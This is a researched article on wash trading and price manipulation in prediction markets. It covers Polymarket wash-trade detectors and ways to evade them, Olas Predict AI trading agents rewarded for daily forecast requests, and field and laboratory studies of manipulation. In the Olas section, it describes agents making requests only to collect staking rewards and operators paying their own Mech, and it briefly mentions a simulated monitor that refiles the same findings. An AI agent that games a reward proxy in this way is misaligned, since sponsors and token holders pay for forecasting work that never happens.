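The researchers describe 18 groups, 16 of which lost money. Together, the groups lost about $86,000 on $920 million of volume, or 9 cents per $1,000. The MAY accounts lost almost nothing, while the largest group, with 109,142 wallets, lost 80 cents per $1,000. If its operators were betting rationally on an airdrop, they must have expected a large one.

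This evidence is strong for the groups it covers, but those groups account for only about 2.1 billion of the 7 billion flagged shares. The researchers also identified some group members by looking for wallets that traded almost exclusively with known members. The method measures something similar, so the good match is partly a result of how they identified members.

Two further checks across the whole platform support the method. Among wallets that closed at least one position, 44 percent of those that scored 0.9 or more typically did so within a minute, compared with 6 percent of those that scored below 0.8. The method does not use speed, so this is a real test. The method also flags almost no trades before June 2024, even with a fixed threshold of 0.8. If it often flagged ordinary trading as wash trading, it should have done so in 2023 as well.

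### Why other detectors give other numbers

An older approach, described in *Detecting and Quantifying Wash Trading on Decentralized Cryptocurrency Exchanges* (Victor and Weintraud, 2021), looks for accounts that repeatedly trade in closed cycles, then for sets of trades that leave every account's position roughly unchanged. Sirolly and colleagues ran a relaxed version of this search on Polymarket. It found only 26.5 percent of the volume that their own method flagged, while their method found 80.5 percent of the volume that the cycle search flagged. These figures imply that the cycle search flagged about 8 percent of all shares.

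The cycle search misses many wash trades because real schemes rarely form complete circles. The chain of 16 wallets bought its shares from one outsider and sold them to others. Even when a scheme does trade in a circle, a single intercepted order can break it. In the group with ten-letter names, the search flagged only 0.1 percent of internal trading.

*The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* uses a much narrower rule. It flags a trade if the same wallet is on both sides, or if two wallets trade and then swap the roles of maker and taker within 128 blockchain blocks, a little over four minutes. Across 600 markets in February and March 2026, this rule flagged 0.97 percent of trading in the median market and 22.2 percent in the highest.

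Wash trading is so concentrated that the median market is a poor guide to the total, so this result doesn't show that wash trading had nearly vanished by 2026. Under the network method, the median market has no wash trading, but the platform's total is still 24.2 percent. The narrow rule also can't detect a chain, in which no two wallets need to trade twice, and a pair of wallets can avoid detection if the same one always places the waiting order. The study describes its figure as a lower bound.

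The 13.8 percent in *Whether Is Not When*, from October 2026, comes from the network method with the same settings. However, the study calculated scores only from its own markets, mainly about geopolitical conflicts, so a wallet's behavior in sports or crypto markets had no effect on its score. The study also counted any trades between a wallet and itself. The figure is therefore weak evidence of whether wash trading on the whole platform had fallen since 2025.

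*The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* measures how concentrated a wallet's trading is by squaring the share of its volume traded with each partner and adding up the squares. Dropping purchases by wallets that score 0.5 or more removed 17.7 percent of wallets but only 3.9 percent of the money paid. This gap makes sense because a newcomer who makes one bet against one seller scores 1. An operator who spreads trades evenly over three wallets scores 0.33 and is not filtered out. The filter is therefore a cautious way to clean data for a study of returns, but a poor estimate of wash trading. According to the study, Akey and colleagues, who compiled its data, apply the same cutoff only to wallets with at least 100 trades, which spares most newcomers.

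| Detector | Markets and period | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Network score | All, to October 2025 | 24.2% of shares |
| Closed cycles | All, to October 2025 | About 8% of shares |
| Swapped roles | 600 markets, February–March 2026 | 0.97% in the median market |
| Network score, selected markets | Mainly geopolitical, to September 2026 | 13.8% of shares |
| Concentrated partners | All with two outcomes, to March 2026 | 3.9% of dollars, 17.7% of wallets |

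The sharpest disagreement is over the 2024 presidential election. In October 2024, Fortune reported an estimate by Chaos Labs, a crypto research firm, that about a third of the volume on the presidential market was wash trading. Chaos Labs excluded traders who appeared to be market makers, then compared the remaining large traders' purchases with their sales, and their volume with the shares they held. But the network method flagged nothing in the markets on Donald Trump and Kamala Harris.

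In both markets, spillover was above 10 percent at every threshold, so by rule the method flagged nothing. This can happen when there are no wash traders, but also when wash traders and ordinary traders are too mixed up to separate, so the zero doesn't show that the trading was genuine. If Chaos Labs was right about those two markets, the platform's total would rise by about 3 percentage points.

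None of these methods works on exchanges that hide who is trading, so researchers have to look for statistical oddities instead. In *Detecting Unusual Trading Patterns on Cryptocurrency Exchanges by Means of Complexity Measures*, Zwydak, Wątorek and colleagues (2026) found that the number of bitcoin and ether trades on the exchange Bitget rose sharply after mid-May 2025 without a matching rise in the amount traded. They say this may indicate artificial trading but does not prove it.

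Such indirect tests can mislead. In *Direct evidence of bitcoin wash trading*, Aloosh and Li (2024) used leaked records from Mt. Gox, a defunct bitcoin exchange, to identify trades in which the same account was both buyer and seller. They tested indirect methods against these known cases, and one kind, based on the tails of statistical distributions, gave conclusions opposite to what the records showed.

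### What the method misses

The estimate depends on choices that no data could settle. The method flags 18 percent of shares with a single threshold of 0.99 for every market, and 29 percent with a threshold of 0.9. Sirolly and colleagues chose the 0.8 floor and the 10 percent limit on spillover partly by checking in diagrams of large markets that the method flagged the obviously strange clusters. This is reasonable, but it means those diagrams can't also serve as an independent test.

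The method missed some groups. It flagged only 9 percent of the trading within a group of 890 wallets that traded in triangles. Many of these triangles did not close, which left some wallets holding shares until the result. Those wallets had starting scores of 0, which pulled their partners' scores down to between 0.8 and 0.9. The older cycle search caught 72 percent of this group's trading, so it is still useful as a second check.

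The method also flagged none of the trading by monasa and its 1,811 short-lived partners. Sirolly and colleagues attribute this to the buffer of at least 3,000 shares that monasa kept while it traded. This explanation seems incomplete, because monasa eventually sold all its shares in the German coalition market to outsiders, and under the published rule, closing a position once is enough for a high starting score in that market.

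Still, an operator can effectively evade the method by holding a buffer of shares until the market resolves. In May 2025, Mazric and a partner took opposite sides of 30,128 shares and later closed all but 3 of them. The method flags most of their group's trading. If they had each kept 151 shares, just over half a percent of the peak, the position would not have counted as closed. One wallet would have held yes shares and the other no shares, so together they would have been certain to get $151 back when the market resolved. A group that did this in every market could bring all its scores down to 0, and the only cost would be having a little money tied up until the markets resolved.

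An operator could also avoid selling. Two wallets buy yes and no shares from each other, then one sends its shares to the other, which converts each yes-no pair back into a dollar. Only the purchase appears in the order book as a trade.

This makes it hard to interpret the fall in flagged trading in the spring of 2025. Polymarket may have cracked down, or farmers may have changed their methods. The share of volume from wallets that both bought and sold in the same markets also fell, to below its level before the surge. This suggests a real decline, because farmers who had only started keeping buffers would still have been doing both. But they may have switched to buying only.

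### Would copies of one AI model look like collusion?

Suppose thousands of people run the same AI model as a trading agent. The copies read the same news and often reach similar conclusions. If they all decide a contract is too cheap, they all buy it from other traders. They hardly trade with each other, so the network method shouldn't flag them. If they also hold their shares until the contract resolves, their scores can't exceed 0.5.

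The risk is greater for agents that make markets. Suppose a group of them always close their positions, do half their trading with each other, and do the rest with customers who trade only with them and hold until the result. The formula gives each agent a score of exactly 0.8, the lowest possible threshold. In a typical market, the limit on spillover would still keep them from being flagged, because two-thirds of the shares they trade go to or from customers. But in an obscure market with few human traders, the agents might do more than 90 percent of their trading with each other, and the method would flag that trading.

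Sirolly and colleagues argue that unrelated wallets may trade mostly with each other in one thin market by chance, but are unlikely to do so in every market they enter unless they coordinate. This is a good argument about people, but it is weaker for copies of a single model, which may pick the same obscure markets at the same hours because they follow the same reasoning. If the copies belong to different owners, their trades change who bears the risk, so they are not wash trades. An investigator can't tell from the trading record alone whether such trades are wash trades, and would need to know who owns the agents or test them directly.

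Detectors that look for similar behavior are much more likely to make this mistake. *The Signal Credibility Index for Prediction Markets* (2026) recommends several ways to group wallets that may belong to one operator, such as by whether they trade in the same direction in more than half of the time periods over 30 days. Independent copies of a model that react to the same news could easily meet that test. The paper acknowledges that none of its steps fully solves the problem without verified identities.

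*Compression-Based Behavioral Similarity for Open-World Sybil Discovery on Ethereum* (2026) compares wallets' histories using file compression. If two histories compress much better together than separately, the wallets behave alike. The method can find Sybil wallets that have no financial links, which is useful when an operator has funded them through an exchange to hide the connection. However, copies of one agent with different owners might look just as similar, so the paper rightly presents its results as candidates for investigation.

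*Coordinated Sniper Cohorts on Pump.fun* (2026), a study of wallets that buy new crypto tokens within moments of launch, gives three possible explanations for wallets acting alike: they have the same operator, their operators share a signal, or their operators are reacting independently to the same information. The author has since withdrawn the study's numerical results, according to *Early-Buyer Groups and Fast-Wallet Teams on a Bonding-Curve Launchpad* (2026), but these explanations do not depend on them.

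### Withholding rewards from flagged trades

Sirolly and colleagues recommend that any future airdrop exclude wash trades. If Polymarket divided a fixed number of tokens in proportion to shares traded, excluding the flagged 24.2 percent would yield about 32 percent more tokens for each remaining share. An honest trader who intercepted a wash order would usually lose nothing, because a trade counts as suspect only if both wallets have high scores.

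The effect on farmers depends on how much of their volume the method catches. The operator in the earlier example expected a reward of 25 cents per $1,000 of volume, assuming half of any fake volume would escape exclusion. If only 5 percent escaped, the expected reward would fall to 2.5 cents. The MAY accounts lost far less than that per $1,000, so exclusion alone would not have stopped them. But at the fees of November 2026, even the cheap 16-wallet chain would cost 16 cents per $1,000, so fees and exclusion together would make both schemes unprofitable.

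With an airdrop, the platform has the large advantage of being able to apply the test after the trading is over. Nobody can erase trades from a public blockchain, so a farmer in 2024 who wanted to be safe would have had to evade every detector anyone might invent before the tokens were distributed. With a weekly bonus, the platform must decide quickly, and farmers soon learn which trades escape detection.

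Punishing individual wallets is less promising. *ZAPs* (2026), a proposed system for distributing crypto rewards, would reduce a wallet's future rewards if its owner sold most of the last reward soon after receiving it. This penalty matters only to someone who intends to keep the wallet. *The Ghosts of Polymarket* (2026), which examines a different abuse of the platform, found that attackers had used tens of thousands of disposable accounts, so blocking accounts one at a time had little effect.

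Excluding wash trades would also leave some empty trading untouched. In a market on whether the San Jose Sharks would win the 2025 Stanley Cup, 3,866 apparent Sybil wallets bought shares at 99.6 cents and sold them back at 99.5. The 12 wallets on the other side appear to have been ordinary market makers, and they made a small profit. The two sides may have been unrelated, so these were not necessarily wash trades, and the method generally does not flag them. The trades cost the 3,866 wallets about 50 cents per $1,000 of volume, which could be worthwhile if the airdrop were generous.

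A platform can also change what it counts. In September 2025, Kalshi, a prediction market that verifies its users' identities, started a volume bonus that covers only trades priced between 3 and 97 cents. This rule excludes the Sharks trades and most of the penny trading that inflates share counts. Sirolly and colleagues suggest relying on open interest instead of volume until platforms can reliably identify genuine trades. An operator can also inflate open interest by holding both sides of a bet, but each dollar of open interest ties up a dollar until the market resolves. The $14,500 behind the MAY accounts' 90 trades could have supported at most $14,500 of open interest.

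## Olas Predict: AI agents paid for daily activity

Olas, a network of AI agents that hold crypto wallets and pay one another for services, publishes its reward terms in advance, whereas Polymarket's traders had to guess whether their volume would ever earn them a token. The operator of an agent that trades in prediction markets earns OLAS, the network's token, if the agent asks other agents for a set number of forecasts each day. The reward is the same whether the forecasts turn out right or wrong.

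The main trading agent in Olas Predict, Omenstrat, has been running since July 2023 on Omen, a prediction market on the Gnosis Chain blockchain. Bets on Omen are in xDAI, a currency worth about a dollar. A newer agent, Polystrat, trades on Polymarket. The company Valory develops much of the software.

### Four kinds of agent

*The Prediction Agent Economy*, an early essay by an Olas co-founder who writes as Oak, describes how the agents divide the work. Market creators turn current events into questions, such as who will win Friday's presidential debate, then open a market for each one and put in the first money. Traders look for open markets and bet in them using forecasts bought from prediction services called Mechs, which are also agents. When the answer should be known, agents called closers pay Mechs to find it and then settle the market.

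According to Oak, the market creators had no real profit motive. The money they put into a market in effect subsidizes information, like the sponsor's money in Hanson's automated market.

Omen's markets also have an automatic counterparty. It holds a pool of yes and no shares and keeps the number of yes shares multiplied by the number of no shares constant when someone trades. The price of a yes share is the number of no shares divided by the total number of shares in the pool. If a creator puts in 10 xDAI, the pool starts with 10 shares of each kind, each priced at 50 cents.

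### From a question to a bet

Valory's guide for people who run the agent themselves, *omenstrat-quickstart*, lists the settings that control each step. As of May 2026, a trader by default considered English-language questions that would close within ten days and came from one approved market creator. It then chose the prediction tool with the best accuracy record nine times out of ten, and otherwise picked one at random so that it kept learning about the others.

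Next, the trader sends the question to a Mech and pays it to estimate the probabilities of yes and no. *Olas Staking & Proof of Active Agent* (Moscatiello, Minarsch and colleagues) describes a Mech that searches Google for recent news and uses an OpenAI model to turn the results into probabilities. The trader compares the Mech's probabilities with the market and bets only if the potential net profit is at least 0.1 xDAI.

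Suppose the Mech gives yes a probability of 0.7, and the trader bets 1 xDAI on yes in the market with 10 shares of each kind. The counterparty turns the 1 xDAI into one yes share and one no share, so it holds 11 of each. It then gives the trader 1.91 yes shares and keeps 9.09, which holds the product at 100 (9.09 × 11). The price of yes rises to about 55 cents. If the Mech is right, the trader's expected payout is 0.7 × 1.91 = 1.34 xDAI, a profit of 34 cents before fees. If the true probability is only 0.5, the trader's expected loss is 4.5 cents, because its own purchase pushed up the price it paid.

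The trader's only evidence about the event is the Mech's answer, so the purchased probability is the closest thing it has to a belief. A bet on yes in this example is sincere. However, many traders can buy the same answer. Oak writes that if 90 percent of traders say yes, that strongly signals that the event will happen. The signal is weaker if most of them run the same software and bought their forecasts from the same Mech.

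### Proof of Active Agent

Staking usually means locking up tokens as a deposit to earn a return. In the scheme that Moscatiello and colleagues call Proof of Active Agent, the deposit earns a return only if the agent also works. The operator deposits OLAS with a staking contract, a program on the blockchain that holds the reward money. At checkpoints about a day apart, the contract checks the agent's activity. For a trader, it checks whether the number of requests the agent has sent to Mechs has risen by a set amount.

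Let ΔN be the number of new requests since the last checkpoint, n the target, T the time that has passed and ρ the reward per second. Then

reward = ρT if ΔN ≥ n, and 0 otherwise.

The target n can differ between contracts because each contract's creator chooses it. The creator cannot change it afterwards, according to Olas' *Get agents reliably doing work for your organization*. An agent may not need to work all day to meet its target. Optimus, an Olas agent with a different job and target, needed about 45 minutes of activity in each 24-hour period, according to its *optimus quickstart*.

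An agent that misses its target at two checkpoints in a row loses its place. Places are limited, and each one requires its own deposit. In the early Alpine program, Valory offered 50 places at 20 OLAS each, with rewards of up to 0.5 OLAS a week, or 130 percent of the deposit a year. Valory's *OLAS AI agents* gives two later examples, 100 places at 100 OLAS each and 20 places at 1,000 OLAS each. The deposits make it expensive to run many agents, but a wealthy operator can still do so.

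The rewards come largely from newly created OLAS. People who have locked up OLAS vote on which contracts to fund, and a contract with at least 0.5 percent of the vote can receive up to 60,000 OLAS per funding period. New tokens dilute the old ones, so everyone who holds OLAS bears some of the cost.

Moscatiello and colleagues list "intelligent predictions" among the scheme's goals, and propose to encourage them by getting traders to consult language models. The number of requests to these models is a proxy for that goal. But they also promote the scheme to blockchains as a source of daily active users. A sponsor who wants usage has reason to pay for requests even if the forecasts are poor.

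### What the reward depends on

The reward formula contains no term for the Mech's answer, the trader's bet or the outcome. According to Valory's guide, a prediction tool sometimes returns invalid results for a while, and an agent may spend a considerable amount on calls whose answers it can't use. The activity check counts those calls as much as useful ones. It also counts requests that lead to no bet because the potential profit is too small.

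Requests beyond the target earn nothing extra. By default, Omenstrat stops trading once it has met the target, though any operator can turn this setting off. The default suits operators for whom trading is mainly a cost, since an operator who expected to profit from every further bet would want the agent to continue. It also limits how much a beginner can lose, which may be why Valory chose it.

Under this default, the number of requests depends on the staking target, but the direction of each bet depends on the Mech's answer. An agent can therefore make some requests only to collect the reward and still bet sincerely every time.

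Whether an operator can profit without forecasting skill depends on costs. Suppose the agent must make ten requests a day at 2 cents each, including blockchain fees, for a total of 20 cents. If it also makes ten 1-xDAI bets with no useful information and loses an average of 4.5 cents on each, the daily cost rises to 65 cents plus trading fees. Alpine paid about 0.07 OLAS a day, so one OLAS would have to be worth about $9 to cover this, or $2.80 if the agent placed no bets. The operator also risks a fall in the token's price. Alpine's weekly reward was 2.5 percent of the deposit, so a price fall of the same size would have cancelled roughly a week's earnings.

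Mechs also earn a fee per request, and their main incentive to be accurate is that traders may stop using them. That incentive works if traders choose tools by their track record, as Omenstrat does by default. A trader run only to meet its target would choose the cheapest tool, and Mechs would have less reason to improve.

An operator can also name a preferred Mech. If a staking contract counts requests to any Mech, an operator could run the Mech too and pay themselves for predictions, much as wash traders buy from themselves. They would lose mainly blockchain fees, because Olas takes no protocol fee, according to its *Data verification*, which documents the network's public statistics. The published totals don't identify who owns each Mech, so they can't show whether this happens.

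### The figures for June 2026

Olas' *Introducing the Agent Economy Explorer* (2026) reports an average of 375 active Omenstrat agents a day in the 30 days to June 14. They made about 521,000 transactions in that time, or about 46 per agent per day, and 68 percent of their predictions were right.

An agent counts as active if it makes one transaction in a day. The figure is a count of wallets, and one person can run as many agents as they like through Pearl, Olas' app. Under the staking rules, an agent that skips two days in a row loses its place, so a steady number of active agents may partly reflect how many places Olas funds.

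The 46 transactions include payments to Mechs, bets and the collection of winnings, so they represent fewer than 46 forecasts. If each question took one of each, they would cover about 15 questions, though the mix is probably less even. In January 2026, Olas' *Prediction Trader is Now Omenstrat* (2026) reported more than 13 million transactions for Olas Predict, of which 10 million were between agents. Olas counts the transactions between agents from its Mech marketplace records, so most of the recorded activity is agents buying and selling services such as predictions. This fits a scheme that pays for requests, but a careful trader would also request predictions on many questions and bet on only some of them.

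The 68 percent is hard to interpret without knowing what the agents paid for their shares. The table assumes every bet was made at the same price and 68 percent won.

| Price paid per share | Average profit per share | Return on money bet, before fees |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | 18 cents | 36% |
| 60 cents | 8 cents | 13% |
| 68 cents | 0 | 0% |
| 75 cents | −7 cents | −9% |

Agents with the same accuracy can thus make a large profit or steadily lose money. An agent could reach 68 percent accuracy by always buying the favorite, or by always answering no if 68 percent of the questions resolved to no. The minimum potential profit rules out some of the easiest bets but leaves plenty of ordinary favorites. By default, the agent would not place a 1-xDAI bet at 95 cents, because it could win only about 5 cents.

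Olas bases its separate success rate on the latest 10,000 bets in closed markets. The public query behind it retrieves the outcome each agent bet on and the final answer, but not the price. Adding the price would let anyone compare the agents with the market.

The final answers may also be unreliable because, in Oak's account, closers buy them from Mechs, the same kind of agent that supplies the forecasts. If one Mech misreads a news story before the event and another makes the same mistake afterwards, the wrong prediction will count as correct in the statistics.

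### Return from trading and return from rewards

Olas' own return figures, partial and final, are more useful than accuracy. The partial return covers only profit from prediction markets, after costs such as the bets, blockchain fees and payments to Mechs. The final return adds staking rewards, converted from OLAS to dollars.

Suppose an agent spends $100 in a month on bets, fees and requests, gets back $92 and earns OLAS worth $15. Its partial return is −8 percent of its spending, and its final return, which includes the reward, is +7 percent. Its operator has a good reason to keep it running only because of the reward. If the token then loses half its value, the final return falls to −0.5 percent even though the forecasts are just as good.

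The partial return takes the market price into account, because an agent makes money only if its shares pay more than they cost. A positive figure would be good evidence that the agents have information the price doesn't reflect. A negative figure would be harder to interpret, because it could come from agents that don't care about the outcome, sincere agents with poor forecasts, or good forecasts whose advantage was too small to cover the cost of buying them.

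Olas calculates these returns from totals for the whole system, so gains by a few skilled agents could hide the losses of many others. The headline figure on Olas' Predict page is the average total return, which includes the rewards. Judging the forecasting requires the partial return, preferably for each agent.

### The case for paying before agents make money

Oak argues mainly that the staking rewards get agents participating and improving "before the agents have matured to be reliably profitable". A Mech has no customers without traders, and traders have little to choose from until several Mechs have built up a record. Moscatiello and colleagues expect rewards to start such an economy and profits from successful agents to replace the rewards over time.

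A reward for buying forecasts can also help cover the cost of research when pay for accuracy does not, as in the earlier squared-error example. It supports research more directly than a bonus for trading volume, because a request to a working Mech at least brings in evidence. Once a trader has paid for a probability, using it costs nothing more and may make money, so even an operator who came for the reward has reason to let the agent bet on it.

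The reward's weakness is that it covers any request, so a trader could buy the same forecast twice, much as Chen and colleagues' simulated monitor filed the same findings again.

The agents also bear their own losses, which disciplines them to a degree that depends on the size of their bets. In the example above, an uninformed bet of 1 xDAI lost 4.5 cents on average. With a bet of 0.025 xDAI, the smallest that Valory's optional betting strategy allows, the average loss before fees would be about three thousandths of a cent. Losses on bets this small would hardly deter anyone.

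### Data that could separate forecasting from farming

An agent that cares about profit should bet more when it sees a larger advantage, so bet size seems the obvious thing to check. Moscatiello and colleagues describe traders that bet this way, but Valory's default is a fixed bet. Operators have to choose the alternative, which uses the Kelly criterion, a formula for making a bankroll grow as fast as possible in the long run. In the formula's simplest form, an agent that assigns probability p to an outcome and can buy at price c bets the fraction (p − c)/(1 − c) of its money.

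With 4 xDAI and a price of 60 cents, the Kelly bet is 0.50 xDAI if the Mech's probability estimate is 0.65, 1 xDAI if it is 0.7 and 2 xDAI if it is 0.8. An agent on the default setting bets the same amount in all three cases, so equal bets are not a sign of farming by themselves. A stronger sign would be if agents that earn rewards consistently bet less than similar agents that don't. Valory lets operators run the trader without staking, which makes this comparison possible, although people who turn down rewards may just have more faith in their agents.

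A better test is whether bets follow the purchased probability. Olas' public records show the question title and time for each request, and the outcome chosen for each bet. Someone who also has the Mechs' answers could check whether agents buy yes when the purchased probability is above the market price and no when it is below. They could also check how often agents pay for the same forecast twice.

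Omenstrat picks its forecasting tool at random one time in ten, which makes this test stronger. If two agents ask about the same question at the same price and are randomly given different tools, any difference in their bets should come from the tools' answers. This is close to an experiment that changes an agent's evidence while keeping its reward the same. Agents running Valory's standard software should pass, because it is programmed to follow the tool's answer, so the test would mainly catch operators who had changed the software.

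Even an agent that follows its Mech may not make the market price more accurate. Valory's *Traders monitoring dashboard* measures how far market prices were from the outcome, and records a market that was off by 25 percent as 0.2876, which is −ln 0.75, the logarithmic score with its sign reversed. The same score can rate a single bet by comparing the prices before and after it. The 1-xDAI bet above moved the price from 0.50 to about 0.55, which gains 0.091 if the event happens and loses 0.100 if it does not. If the true probability is 0.7, the average gain is 0.034. If it is 0.5, the average is slightly below zero, so an uninformed agent would expect to earn nothing from a reward based on this score.

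Activity after the daily target is another clue, but agents stop at the target by default, so most of those that stop may belong to people who never looked at the settings. Continuing is more informative, because the operator has chosen to trade when no further reward is available that day.

The end of a reward program could provide a cleaner test. By early April 2026, Polystrat agents had made nearly 14,700 trades in 1,750 markets, according to Olas (2026). A month later, Valory closed Polystrat to new users and announced that staking would last only until the existing incentives ran out (*A short update on Pearl*, 2026). If existing users kept trading after the incentives ran out, they probably expected to profit from the bets themselves. Their reasons for stopping would be less clear, because Valory made the change after Polymarket altered its wallets, and Valory warned of further disruptions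 for anyone who continued.

Omenstrat avoids that problem. Its staking contracts hold separate funds and stop paying when those funds run out, which can happen at different times while the markets stay the same. An analyst could compare agents whose contract has just run out of money with agents in the same markets whose rewards continue. If requests fall sharply in the first group but not in the second, the lost requests were being made for the rewards. The remaining bets would show how much forecasting the operators thought worth doing without rewards.

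## Trades made to move a price or an outcome

A price manipulator takes a real position, unlike a wash trader, who buys from another wallet they own. The manipulator buys from strangers at a price they think is too high, and can lose the money. They accept this risk because a different price would benefit them elsewhere. Politicians have bet on themselves to appear likely to win, and the vaccine maker mentioned earlier would gain from a higher flu forecast.

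The cost of manipulation is easy to calculate in Hanson's automated market. In the earlier example, a trader spent $51.08 on "yes" shares and moved the price from 0.5 to 0.7. Suppose a manipulator makes the same trade to show the public a price of 0.7, but believes the probability is 0.5. At that probability the shares are worth $42.36 on average, so the manipulator expects to lose $8.72. Anyone else who believes the probability is 0.5 can then trade the price back down and expect to gain $8.72, so the manipulator has in effect added to the sponsor's payment for accuracy.

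### Why manipulators may make prices more accurate

The Overcoming Bias post *Rah Price Manipulators* describes manipulators as "in essence noise traders", meaning people whose trades are unrelated to what the contract is worth. Noise traders lose money on average to people who know more, so having more of them in a market makes research more profitable and should attract more informed traders.

Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, added a manipulator to a market model by the economist Albert Kyle. In Kyle's model, the dealer who sets the price sees only the total of all orders and can't tell which come from informed traders. The manipulator wants the price to be near some target. If the manipulator usually wants a high price, the dealer expects the extra buying and discounts it, so the average target has no effect on the price. The dealer still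 doesn't know the exact target, and this uncertainty acts as noise that hides the informed traders' orders, so they can buy more before the price moves against them.

In the simplest version of Kyle's model, which has no manipulator, one trader knows the asset's value and the others trade at random. If σᵥ is the standard deviation of the value and σᵤ that of the random orders, the informed trader expects a profit of ½σᵥσᵤ. Knowing the price removes half of the variance in the value, however large σᵤ is. Doubling σᵤ therefore doubles the informed trader's expected profit but leaves the price just as accurate. The price becomes more accurate only if the higher profit leads more people to do research.

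The argument fails if nobody can learn more before someone uses the price to make a decision. It also fails if traders don't have enough money to oppose the manipulator, or if they mistake the manipulator for an expert, because a trader who thinks a large buyer knows something will raise their own estimate instead of selling. Finally, it fails if the manipulator can change the event itself.

### Laboratory markets

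In 2006 Hanson, Oprea and Porter ran laboratory markets in which some traders had an extra incentive to push the price. These traders made biased offers, but the others expected this and changed the prices at which they were willing to trade. Prices were as accurate as in markets without manipulators.

Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, got the opposite result with manipulators who had plenty of money and cared only about moving the price. Prices stopped reflecting what the traders knew and misled people who used them to make forecasts. The two results are compatible because these manipulators could outspend the traders who might have corrected the prices.

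Manipulators can also do harm without moving the price. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan studied managers who could base their decisions on a market. The managers underused the information in prices when manipulators were present. Suspecting manipulation also led them to choose worse policies when no one was manipulating the market.

### Random shocks to 817 markets

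Early field evidence suggested that real markets recover quickly. In an experiment published in 1998, Camerer bet on racehorses and canceled the bets about 12 minutes later. Their effect on the odds vanished within about 20 minutes. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025), Rasooly and Rozzi report a much larger test on Manifold, a platform where users bet a play currency called mana. At the time, users could convert 100 mana into a $1 charitable donation.

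Between December 2023 and April 2024, the researchers picked 817 markets and randomly assigned each to one of three groups. In the first group, they bought yes shares until the price rose by 5 percentage points. In the second, they bought no shares until it fell by 5, and in the third they did nothing. Their trades carried no information, so in a perfectly efficient market the 10-point gap between the first two groups should have disappeared.

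| Time since the trade | Gap between the yes and no groups | Share of the shift undone |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | 0% |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

The 60-day figure includes 46 markets that had already resolved, where no shift could remain. Without them the gap was 5.9 points.

Rasooly and Rozzi offer two explanations. Traders who dislike risk and have limited money will correct a wrong price only part of the way. In a simulation of 11 traders with very different opinions, this alone left about 60 percent of the shift in place. Traders may also learn from the price. If a trader's original belief is π and the price is p, the model sets their new belief at

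λp + (1 − λ)π,

where λ is how much they trust the market. A trader who believed 0.50 and sees a price of 0.55 moves to 0.525 if λ is one half, and then has less reason to sell. If λ is 1, the traders accept the new price completely and none of the shift disappears.

The differences between markets fit this account. After a week, the shift had shrunk by 33 percent in markets with at least the median number of traders, compared with 17 percent in the rest. Traders could check the price against another estimate if Metaculus, a separate forecasting site, had the same question. In those markets the shift had shrunk by 47 percent, compared with 23 percent in the others. But only about 9 percent of the markets had a match on Metaculus, so this difference could be due to chance.

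Traders also had very little to gain by correcting the price. The researchers left out any market where moving the price by 5 points would have cost more than 200 mana, or $2. Many Manifold markets use the same pricing formula as Omen, and under that formula a trader who reverses a $2 push away from even odds expects to gain less than 10 cents. Many people would not bother to trade for that amount, although automated traders might.

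A follow-up on 110 markets used a currency that traders could exchange for dollars. The researchers moved each price by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72. The gap between the two groups again shrank over six days but did not close. It seemed to shrink faster than in the main experiment, but the sample was too small to be sure.

These markets were small, so the results don't show what would happen where millions of dollars are at stake. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that manipulated prices would be harder to correct in a larger market, because a 4-point shift costs more to undo there and other traders may find an expensive trade more convincing. However, a larger market also offers traders more money for correcting a price, which should help it recover.

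### A rich trader with a strong opinion

Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, studied large traders with an agent-based model, a simulation in which many programmed traders follow simple rules. The traders bet on an election, and one of them may be a "whale", with far more money than the rest and a biased view of the result. At each step, a trader with valuation V receives a noisy signal M about the true state of the race and updates to

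(1 − s)(M − b) + sV,

where b is the trader's bias and s is their stubbornness. The price then moves up or down according to whether the traders want to buy or sell on balance.

Ordinary traders have no bias and a stubbornness of about 0.3. On average, an error in their valuation shrinks to 30 percent after one step and to 3 percent after three. If their stubbornness were 0.9, 73 percent would remain after three steps.

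The whale moved the price temporarily. The shift was proportional to the whale's share of the money multiplied by its error, so a whale with 20 percent of the money and an error of 10 points has about the same effect as one with 10 percent and an error of 20 points. The shift was larger and lasted longer when the other traders learned slowly or partly followed the market price.

A simulation like this can show that a few simple rules are enough to produce a lasting distortion, and which of them matter most, but not how often real markets behave this way. It also builds in part of the recovery by giving every trader a fresh signal centered on the truth at every step. Traders in a real election market may wait weeks for a good poll, and the polls may all share the same error.

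The simulated whale may well be sincere, since the model gives it a wrong valuation and no outside motive. To other traders, its orders look the same as a manipulator's. This problem arose in 2024, when a French trader bet about $45 million on Polymarket that Donald Trump would win the US presidential election, temporarily pushing up Trump's price. Some observers suspected him of trying to make Trump look like the favorite. The trader told the Wall Street Journal that he had commissioned private polls asking people how they expected their neighbors to vote, because he thought some Trump supporters would not admit their own choice.

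If this account is right, the market worked as its designers hoped, because someone paid for new evidence and traded on it, and the price moved toward the eventual result. Trump's victory doesn't show whether the trader was sincere, since a manipulator holding the same shares would have won the same amount. Poll results dated before the bets would be better evidence. The pattern of orders may also help, because an informed buyer has reason to buy gradually to keep the price low, while a manipulator wants the price to rise and has less reason to hide their buying.

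Smart and colleagues suggest that regulators consider limits on the size of trades or budgets. PredictIt, an older US platform, capped each trader at $3,500 per market in 2025. Under that cap, someone would need nearly 13,000 accounts to bet $45 million. A cap would weaken a manipulator, but it would also have given the French trader little reason to pay for polls.

### Betting on bitcoin, then moving it

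These traders could change only the price of a contract, but on some contracts a trader can also change the result. In February 2026 Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if bitcoin's price is at least as high at the end of a five-minute period as at the start. These periods, or cycles, run back to back, day and night. Until August the result depended on single readings of a reference price that combined prices from many exchanges. Someone who held "up" shares could therefore buy bitcoin in the last few seconds to try to raise the reference price to its starting level or higher.

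In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) looked for such pushes on Binance, the largest crypto exchange. They measured net order flow, the difference between what traders bought and sold by accepting waiting orders. After the launch, the size of this flow in the last ten seconds of a cycle, relative to the rest of the cycle, was 50 percent higher than before Polymarket offered any such contracts.

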